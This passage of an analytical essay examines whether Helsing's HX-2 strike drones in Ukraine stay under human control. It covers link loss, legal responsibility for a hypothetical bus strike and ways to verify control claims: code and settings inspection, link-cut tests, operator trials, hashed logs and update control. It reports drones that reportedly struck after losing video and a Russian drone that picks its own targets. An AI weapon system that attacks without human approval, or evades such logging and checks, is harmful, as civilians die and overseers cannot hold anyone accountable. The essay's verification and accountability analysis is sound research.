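The source in Rozouvan's article also said that the HX-2 gives its user "complete control" because it does not need Starlink. Control here means that an American company cannot switch off the connection. Helsing's promise concerns a different kind of control, since a drone could have this independence and still pick its own targets. A radio link that survives jamming does help human control, though, because the drone can keep sending its operator requests for approval.

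The promise of human control is tested only when the link fails before anyone has confirmed a target and the drone could continue on its own. This could happen by spring 2026, because Black's crew near Pokrovsk was flying drones that could identify targets but were still vulnerable to jamming.

Brünjes gave Helsing's most explicit answer in July 2025, when Ukrinform asked him whether a drone that had lost its signal could continue, find a target and strike it. "Technically, yes," he said, but Helsing was not implementing this for Ukrainian forces at that time. He said a drone without contact could complete a strike the operator had already authorised, but would turn back if nobody had approved a target. This distinction, missing from other reports of Helsing's press event, makes his statement that a drone turns back much easier to reconcile with terminal guidance.

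He also explained that the software can "re-identify" a target by comparing the time and an object's direction of movement, coordinates and appearance, supposedly with 99.9 per cent accuracy. If that figure held up in combat, about three drones in 3,000 missions would follow the wrong vehicle. The figure measures only whether the software finds the same vehicle again, not whether that vehicle was a legitimate target.

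Brünjes said autonomous attacks were left switched off because the drones operate on Ukrainian territory, where there is a fine moral line. This makes sense around Donetsk, where Ukrainian civilians live under occupation. But units near the Russian border may want to fire into Russia. Taken literally, his reason would not apply there, even though the law protects Russian civilians just as much. His reason and the phrase "at that time" describe a setting for one customer in one phase of the war, and Helsing could change it without breaking its word.

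### What operators report

Two groups of Ukrainian soldiers have publicly described who picks the target. In Black's crew, the pilot confirms a target that the AI has selected. The 59th Brigade's operators say that a person detects the target and locks onto it before the AI takes over. In both accounts, a person decides on the particular target. The accounts may differ because the crews use different settings or software versions, or because the journalists simplified them.

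These accounts are the best evidence so far that Helsing's promise holds in combat, because they come from the weapon's users rather than its seller. However, they describe only normal operation. Neither crew explains what its drone does if the link fails before confirmation, how long pilots usually look at a target, or how often they reject one. DW's reporter did not see the confirmation either, because the mission was aborted and she was not present for the later hit. The crew showed a reconnaissance drone's video of that hit, but the video doesn't show whether the pilot had confirmed the lorry as a target.

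Black described his task as destroying Russian supply routes, and his crew's reported hit was on a lorry. Lorries are harder for a pilot to judge than tanks, the usual example, because many civilians in occupied territory drive them. Even when the software correctly labels an object "lorry", the pilot still needs to know where it came from, what it carries and who else uses the road. A reconnaissance crew that has followed the lorry from a depot may have far better information about this than the HX-2's software or its pilot.

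Helsing told Bloomberg in early 2025 that it knew of cases in which its software had destroyed equipment after the video link was lost. According to Militarnyi's summary, the drone itself had "captured and hit the target". This is ordinary terminal guidance if the drone locked on before the video failed, but if it locked on afterwards, nobody could have confirmed the target, and these would be attacks without human approval. It seems more likely that the drone locked on before the video failed, because Brünjes later described the HF-1 as staying on a target once it has locked on. But Helsing presented the cases as a selling point, apparently without saying when the lock had happened.

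### AI in Ukraine's other drones

Helsing's crews seem to work much like the rest of Ukraine's drone forces. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, finds that Ukraine wants AI to reduce soldiers' direct involvement, but that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration. Progress has been in partial autonomy, above all in the air, and human oversight remains critical for decisions to attack. Typically, a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch.

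The last stretch of flight is a practical place to start automating because the operator can lose contact with the drone there. Jamming tends to be worst near a valuable target. Even without jamming, the curve of the earth can hide a low-flying drone from a distant antenna, since the radio waves drones use travel roughly in straight lines. Over flat ground, a drone 80 kilometres away loses direct contact with an antenna at ground level below about 380 metres. If it dives from that height at 45 degrees and 220 kilometres per hour, it flies for almost nine seconds without its operator before impact.

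A relay aircraft or a tall mast would shorten that gap, and Helsing has not disclosed how the HX-2's link works, so this is only a rough illustration. But it shows that a deep strike may well end without contact even when nobody is jamming. The operator then has to confirm earlier than in a short-range strike. Longer range is one of the HX-2's main attractions for Ukrainian units, and it makes the early confirmation more important.

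The best-known reported exception in this war is the V2U, a Russian strike drone that navigates without satellites and reportedly identifies targets by itself (Sheehan 2025, *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*). According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day in 2025 and training their AI in combat. A swarm of seven reportedly attacked a civilian area. Sheehan's university essay relies on other people's reports, many of them from the Ukrainian side, so the details may be wrong.

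If the account is broadly right, Ukraine already faces the kind of unscrupulous opponent that Brünjes worried about. Yet the soldiers who fly the HX-2 still describe a human confirmation, at least to journalists. This is evidence against the view that one side's autonomous weapons quickly force the other side to follow, but only modest evidence, because Ukraine may have held back for practical reasons that an update could remove, such as software that cannot tell a burnt-out lorry from a working one.

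The word "oversight" is as vague in the CSIS study as it is when applied to Helsing's CONTRA. More than 10,000 Hornets were launched in three months, or about 110 a day, so practice may vary a lot among Ukrainian units. General statements about how Ukraine uses AI drones describe, at best, what units usually do.

### Who answers for a strike

In a hypothetical case, an HX-2 hits a bus 70 kilometres behind the front and kills the passengers. Germany paid for the drone, Helsing built it and wrote the software, a Ukrainian commander ordered the launch, and a Ukrainian pilot confirmed the target.

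Ukraine, as a state, is responsible for how its armed forces use the German drones. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a war is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. The protocol makes no exception for donated weapons or software errors. The German government takes the same position.

The pilot and the commander can be individually responsible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the situation, including the camera and the time available. A pilot who approved a clear picture of a bus could face a war crimes charge. A pilot who saw a frozen image labelled "lorry" probably made an honest mistake and is unlikely to be convicted. A commander who knew the video kept freezing but still demanded quick confirmations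 might be more to blame than the pilot.

Germany could be responsible for assisting the strike, though not for the strike itself. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state that helps another break international law shares some of the responsibility if it knows the circumstances. The Arms Trade Treaty also requires states to assess, before exporting weapons, whether they might be used in serious violations of the law of war. Paying for a drone that later hits a bus by mistake falls well short of complicity. Germany would find it much harder to defend continued supplies if it knew that the drones' software regularly mistook buses for lorries.

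Germany has learned a good deal about the drones since the first deliveries. In January 2025 the government told parliament that it had no experience with such drones. By November its defence ministry had a presentation on failed launches, missing AI functions and unused stocks, and it also received the Ukrainian document with the 14 attacks. The published parts of these documents do not mention strikes on civilians. But the ministry evidently gets detailed reports from the front, so it could not easily claim ignorance if such strikes occurred.

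Helsing's legal position is the least settled. The rules on state responsibility do not apply to companies, and German criminal law punishes only individuals. An employee who knowingly helped with a war crime could face prosecution, but an engineer who overlooked a software error would be unlikely to. Ukraine might have a claim against Helsing under its contract. The victims might sue over a defective product, but they would need evidence about a drone that had destroyed itself.

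These rules fit a manufacturer that has no role after the sale, but Helsing stays involved. Brünjes told Ukrinform that conditions at the front change about every two weeks and that a company has to "be part of the process". A spokesperson told DW in January 2026 that Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 at the front together with Helsing staff, and Black's crew has a support chat with the company. Soldiers can therefore report a bad label and get a fix within weeks, but Helsing's involvement also weakens any claim that it has no influence over how the drones work after delivery.

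The decision to keep autonomous attacks switched off seems to be partly Helsing's. Brünjes told Ukrinform that "we" were not implementing the function for Ukrainian forces, whereas Fiorenza reports him as saying that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition. The two statements concern different functions, and each may result from an agreement between the company and its customer. But if Helsing can withhold a function from a foreign army, it helps decide what that army's weapons may do without human involvement.

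Helsing's share of the blame for the bus strike would depend on what went wrong. If the pilot misjudged a clear picture, Helsing bears little blame. If the pilot confirmed a lorry and the software later switched to the bus, the error lies in the re-identification that Helsing advertises as 99.9 per cent accurate. If the drone attacked although nobody had confirmed a target, someone must have enabled a function that Helsing says it withheld. Ukraine would owe the victims an explanation in all three cases, but to know what had happened it would need data from the drone, and the wreck would be in Russian hands.

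## How a claim of human control could be verified

A strike drone usually destroys itself along with its target, so investigators depend on what people recorded before the strike and on how the drone behaved in tests. To know what to record and test, they need a definition of human control that a weapon could fail to meet. Philosophers have proposed a stricter definition than "a human is in the loop", which is too loose for this purpose.

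### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a neighbour collapse in the street and know that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. Their mind causes their behaviour, but good reasons cannot change it. Similarly, an operator can press the button that causes an attack without being in control of the attack.

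The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions for control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks and spare civilians. The system tracks these reasons if it attacks a tank but would not have attacked a bus in its place. "System" here includes the operator and the interface, so the drone doesn't have to make the distinction alone if an operator can see the bus and stop the attack.

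A record of hits cannot establish tracking, because it does not show what would have happened in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but only detected snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone's software could likewise learn to recognise the churned mud around tanks, and hit twenty tanks in a row on a muddy range. Testers have to change the circumstances and see whether the attack changes too. They need to find out whether it would stop if the target were a tractor, or if a bus pulled up beside the tank after the confirmation, and how late the operator could still call it off.

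The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justly hold that person responsible. If programmers know the software's limits but consider commanders responsible, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software, nobody meets the condition. For a strike drone, one would ask who knew how often this version mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, and whether that person expected to answer for the result. The HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk met part of the condition, because its commander knew that the drone could not tell a wreck from a working tank.

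Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users must check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unreasonably difficult. On this view, Helsing must give its operators usable information about the software's errors.

Neither condition sets a minimum reliability for a drone. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town may satisfy both, so proof of control does not make a strike lawful.

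### Rewording the promise

A company's promise of human control usually needs rewording before anyone can check it. The reworded claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes this method for office software that sends emails by itself, but the method also applies to drones.

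Brünjes's statement that a human has to sign off each attack might be reworded as a claim that can be checked, such as "In March, every HX-2 that this brigade launched attacked only an object that an operator had confirmed after launch." One authenticated attack without a confirmation would disprove this claim. To support it, auditors would need evidence about every attack, and if records were missing, they would have to conclude that nobody can tell whether it is true.

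Suppose the brigade launched 200 drones. Its records show confirmed attacks by 150 and crashes or returns for 30, but nothing for the other 20. The brigade could truthfully report that an operator confirmed every documented attack. But the 20 drones without records probably lost their links, and an unapproved attack is most likely when the link is lost.

Five kinds of check could supply the evidence.

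### Inspecting code and settings

To check that a drone waits for confirmation, an inspector needs the source code, the settings files and the finished software as installed on the drone. The settings matter as much as the code because, as Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. If the HX-2 has such a setting, the inspector should find out who can change it and whether the drone records the change.

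Inspecting the hardware would help less. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests examining whether a weapon contains AI chips and which subsystems they control. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence against autonomy, but its presence inconclusive. The HX-2 needs onboard AI to steer its final dive, so finding an AI chip in it would neither prove nor disprove human control.

Inspecting the code cannot verify human control if the drones in the field run different software. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) expects armed forces to reject such inspections as much too intrusive, and warns that a state could quickly upload a modified version afterwards. Intrusiveness is less of a problem for the Bundeswehr, which would be examining its own purchase, but the software on its drones could also be changed after an inspection.

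### Cutting the link before confirmation

For this test, the Bundeswehr would need a drone with an inert warhead, an object that the drone's software recognises as a target, and a way to cut the operator's link to the drone. Testers would let the drone find the object, cut the link before the operator confirms, and observe what the drone does.

A rule in a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense could serve as the pass criterion. If communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not by itself select and engage targets that nobody selected beforehand. The department replaced that directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a presidential memorandum ordered another update in June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. German testers could still use the 2012 rule, whatever the current American text requires. They would have to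 define "selected", which, like Helsing's word "re-identify", could refer to the operator's choice or only to the original target report. To test Helsing's promise, they should count only the operator's choice.

A few successful tests would not be enough. If the drone holds back in all of 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 successful runs, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent, but most of these runs would have to be simulated. Inspecting the code helps because it can show whether the rule also holds in untested situations.

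Real jamming may also freeze the video while the command channel still works, so that the operator confirms a target from an image that is ten seconds old. Or the operator may not answer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for civilian AI systems, treats an unavailable human as a failure that needs an explicit rule, such as a time limit, another approver or a safe fallback. For a strike drone, the safe fallback is to abandon the attack, and a drone that attacks without an answer should fail the test.

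### Targets that operators must refuse

Even if a drone always waits for approval, its operator may approve everything, so operators need testing too. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence software, calls meaningful human control "not yet a validated interface". It recommends that defence agencies test how people override and abort missions, using real operators under realistic conditions.

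Such a trial needs a range or simulator with tanks, tractors, buses and burnt-out wrecks, and operators, some of them late in a shift, who each handle several drones at once. The operators should not know how many of the proposed targets are wrong. Wrong targets should also be rare, as they would be with a good weapon. If 5 in 100 proposals are wrong, the testers need 1,200 decisions to get 60 chances to observe a refusal. Twenty operators could make 60 decisions each in a simulator. The testers should also put some tractors on a muddy tank range and some tanks on a farm, in case the software has learned to recognise the background instead of the vehicle.

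The trial can measure how many wrong targets the software and the operator together fail to reject. The results may be too favourable, since people who know they are being tested tend to take more care. A manufacturer could also train its software on the range's decoys, so the testers would need new ones each time.

### Logs of what the operator saw

A log should let an outsider reconstruct what the operator saw, when and for how long. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lists what belongs in the record of a human decision: who approved, with what authority, what information they had in front of them, what they decided and when.

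The approval must also apply to a specific target. In one of Zhao's examples, an office agent emails a document after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment, and the approval server has none for this email, so the click does not count. A drone's log should also tie each confirmation to one object, with its image and position. Otherwise, an army could pass off the confirmation of one lorry as approval for the next.

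Altmann's proposal for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons shows how to make such logs trustworthy. Armies would record the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. Software would compute a hash of the recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit and that nobody can use to reconstruct the original. An outside organisation would at first collect only the hashes. Months later, when the information would no longer help the enemy, it would ask for some of the recordings, chosen at random or on suspicion, and check that they still produce the same hashes.

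An outside copy of the log is essential. *Hearsay* (2026), which assesses the records that AI agents keep, gives full marks for tamper evidence only if outsiders can check a log against something the system did not write itself. But a hash can only reveal changes to recorded entries, so auditors also need a second source to find missing ones. Stock figures could help. If a brigade received 100 drones and has 40 left, it has to account for the other 60.

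Human control of a strike drone is harder to verify because the drone's recorder is destroyed in the attack. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station before it attacks, but it can't do so when the link is down, which is the case most in dispute. The control station's log may still show whether anyone confirmed the target. If a complete log records that contact ended at 14:02 without a confirmation, and a reconnaissance drone films the HX-2 hitting a lorry at 14:09, then nobody confirmed that target after launch.

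Good records do not guarantee good oversight, however. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. The Act exempts military systems, but the distinction applies to them too, because an army can keep perfect records of approvals that were given carelessly.

### An approval after 1.5 seconds

Suppose a log contains these entries for an attack on a lorry.

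| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Software marks an object as a military lorry and asks for confirmation |
| 14:02:11.5 | Operator 7 confirms the object |
| 14:02:12.0 | Drone begins its attack |

If the log is authentic, it proves that the drone waited and that someone using operator 7's account approved this object before the attack. Taken literally, the promise that a person decides on each attack was kept.

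The log does not show whether the operator judged the target. A second and a half is barely enough time to notice a box on a screen and press a button, a reflex that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not count as control. But the operator may already have followed the lorry for a minute and watched soldiers load shells onto it, in which case the 1.5 seconds were only the end of a longer, sound decision.

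A recording of the operator's screen from the minutes before the confirmation would show whether the operator had a real opportunity to judge. If the lorry first appeared at 14:02:09, the operator had only 2.5 seconds and could not have found out where it came from. If it had been in view since 14:01, large and sharp, the operator could have judged it properly. The recording has to include the other video windows, because an operator who answered prompts from three other drones in that minute was probably not watching this one. It would still be impossible to know what the operator actually thought, as Zhao concedes about human approvers in general.

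Logs of many attacks are more informative than the log of one. Suppose trials found that 5 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong, and a unit has confirmed 400 targets without refusing any. Unless the software did much better at the front than in the trials, the unit confirmed about 20 wrong targets.

### Controlling updates

A drone's software can change after the drone has passed its tests. CSET proposes hashing approved code so that inspectors can later check that nobody has changed it. A control station could run this check before every launch and block the launch if the drone has unapproved software. *White paper* proposes listing the versions of AI models in the same ledger as a system's other software components. An investigator could then look up which version flew on a given day and which tests it had passed.

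Deciding which updates need new tests is harder. Brünjes has said that conditions at the front change about every two weeks, and no army will collect 1,200 operator decisions that often. Engineers could keep the rule that the drone must wait for confirmation separate from the rest of the software, so that navigation updates never change it. But a retrained recognition network needs at least a short new trial with operators, because it may start to propose tractors as targets even though the drone still waits for approval. The whole check fails if the manufacturer alone decides which changes are minor, or if soldiers can change important settings without changing the version number.

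### Who could be allowed to look

Armies have military reasons for secrecy, which the government gave parliament, and companies have commercial ones, since Stark could learn a lot from Helsing's code. But inspectors can examine evidence without publishing it. For example, they could announce that no drone attacked without confirmation in 300 link-loss tests, which would reveal little to Russia beyond what Brünjes has already told journalists. Error rates are more sensitive, so inspectors might announce only that operators met a secret threshold.

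The defence ministry could most easily provide inspectors with security clearances, but it chose these drones and wants the purchase to succeed. Parliament is more independent. The Bundestag's defence committee can act as a committee of inquiry, and the commissioner for the armed forces can visit units unannounced, but neither is equipped to examine source code or run trials with operators. The best arrangement is probably an independent body of engineers with security clearances that reports in full to the defence committee and in summary to the public.

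Chemical and nuclear weapons inspections are international precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how chemical weapons inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare declarations with trade records. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise inspection. Nuclear inspectors similarly combine visits with remote surveillance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Gaps in monitoring are a bigger problem for drones than for chemicals, because a software setting can be changed in seconds, while a stockpile takes time to hide. Altmann would therefore have inspectors check records of attacks as well as the weapons.

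Campaigners can also monitor weapons without official access. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, notes that a non-governmental monitor has in practice become the respected verification mechanism for landmines and cluster munitions. Those weapons leave physical traces that outsiders can find, but such traces would not show whether a human approved an attack.

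A claim of human control is hardest to verify when a foreign army uses the weapons. Ukraine holds the records of its attacks, and Germany is not entitled to see them just because it paid for the drones. Germany could make sealed logs a condition of future deliveries. Ukraine might agree to release the logs after some months, since good records would also protect it against false accusations, but it could reasonably refuse while it is fighting for survival.

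Without Ukraine's cooperation, investigators would have to rely on wrecks and observed behaviour. Kallenborn writes that recovered drones may contain flight logs, images and video, and that reactions too fast for a person may point to autonomy. Encryption and self-destruction limit what investigators can recover. Russia would hold most of the HX-2 wrecks and has an interest in finding violations. Fast reactions are also ambiguous evidence, because the HX-2 steers by software even after a person has confirmed the target. If it swerved suddenly after a fleeing lorry, that would not show whether a person had chosen the lorry.

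### Should a person have to approve each attack?

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that approval of each attack is the wrong standard. Armies have long used missile defences that fire without individual approval, and a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine cannot see what will set it off. If control required a decision about each target at the moment of attack, nobody could use such weapons responsibly.

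For Wood, control therefore lies in the rules that people set before an attack. For example, a drone might reliably tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when farmers are at home, make it switch itself off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree on a target. The drone then carries out the commander's decision, even though nobody approves the strike on a particular tank.

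Wood argues that having a person approve each attack may even weaken control. Someone who launches a drone that needs no such approval has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas someone who receives one recommendation after another may stop thinking and defer to the machine. Experiments on automation bias partly support this. DiNapoli similarly complains that talk of "the loop" ignores earlier human decisions and encourages policymakers to insert a human somewhere and do nothing more. Schraagen (2024) argues that bounded autonomy makes meaningful human control of military systems possible.

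Limiting where drones operate can prevent more wrong attacks than having an operator approve targets. Suppose, as a rough example, that software mistakes one in ten civilian vehicles for a tank. In 500 missions over a small, nearly empty stretch of front, drones that attack without anyone approving the targets come across 10 civilian vehicles and attack one. In 500 missions over a wide area with normal traffic, drones that need approval come across 1,000 and propose attacking 100. An operator who catches 80 of these mistakes still permits 20 wrong attacks.

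Critics usually reply that this standard weakens individual responsibility. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that human control protects human dignity and promotes accountability for unlawful acts. If a drone hits a bus within the permitted area and time, the commander can say that the limits were sensible and the risk was small, and the engineers can say the same about the error rate. Both may be right, in which case nobody is held responsible for the deaths. Wood replies that the commander remains responsible for using the drone, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. That is a reasonable view of moral responsibility, but a court would struggle to convict someone for sensibly taking a small risk. Individual approval makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but only if the operator had a clear picture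 of the bus.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to happen at the moment of attack, but they doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition. A commander would have to consider the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of hacking, the operators' training, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Ordering commanders to take responsibility for all this does not give them that understanding. If limits replaced approval, inspectors would have to test the commanders as well as the operators.

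Wood also rejects the tracking condition, arguing that an owner controls a thermostat even though it cannot detect that a sick colleague needs a warmer room. But the condition applies to the machine and its users together, and the owner can turn up the heating. Nobody can make a similar correction to a drone that is out of contact.

Wood assumes throughout that armies act in good faith, an assumption an inspector cannot make. But limits on flight area and time are much easier for an inspector to verify than an operator's attention. If a drone is supposed to shut down after ten minutes, a tester can check this with a stopwatch.

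The right standard probably depends on the setting, as Sauer proposes in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*. A frigate on the high seas can defend itself automatically against incoming missiles and remain under human control. When infantry use a strike drone in a town, Sauer thinks a human must select and engage the target, for ethical and legal reasons. This seems right for the HX-2 and the Virtus wherever civilians may be present. Limits and operator approval also work well together. If the operator from the calculation also checked the targets on the nearly empty stretch of front, wrong attacks there would fall from one in 500 missions to one in 2,500.
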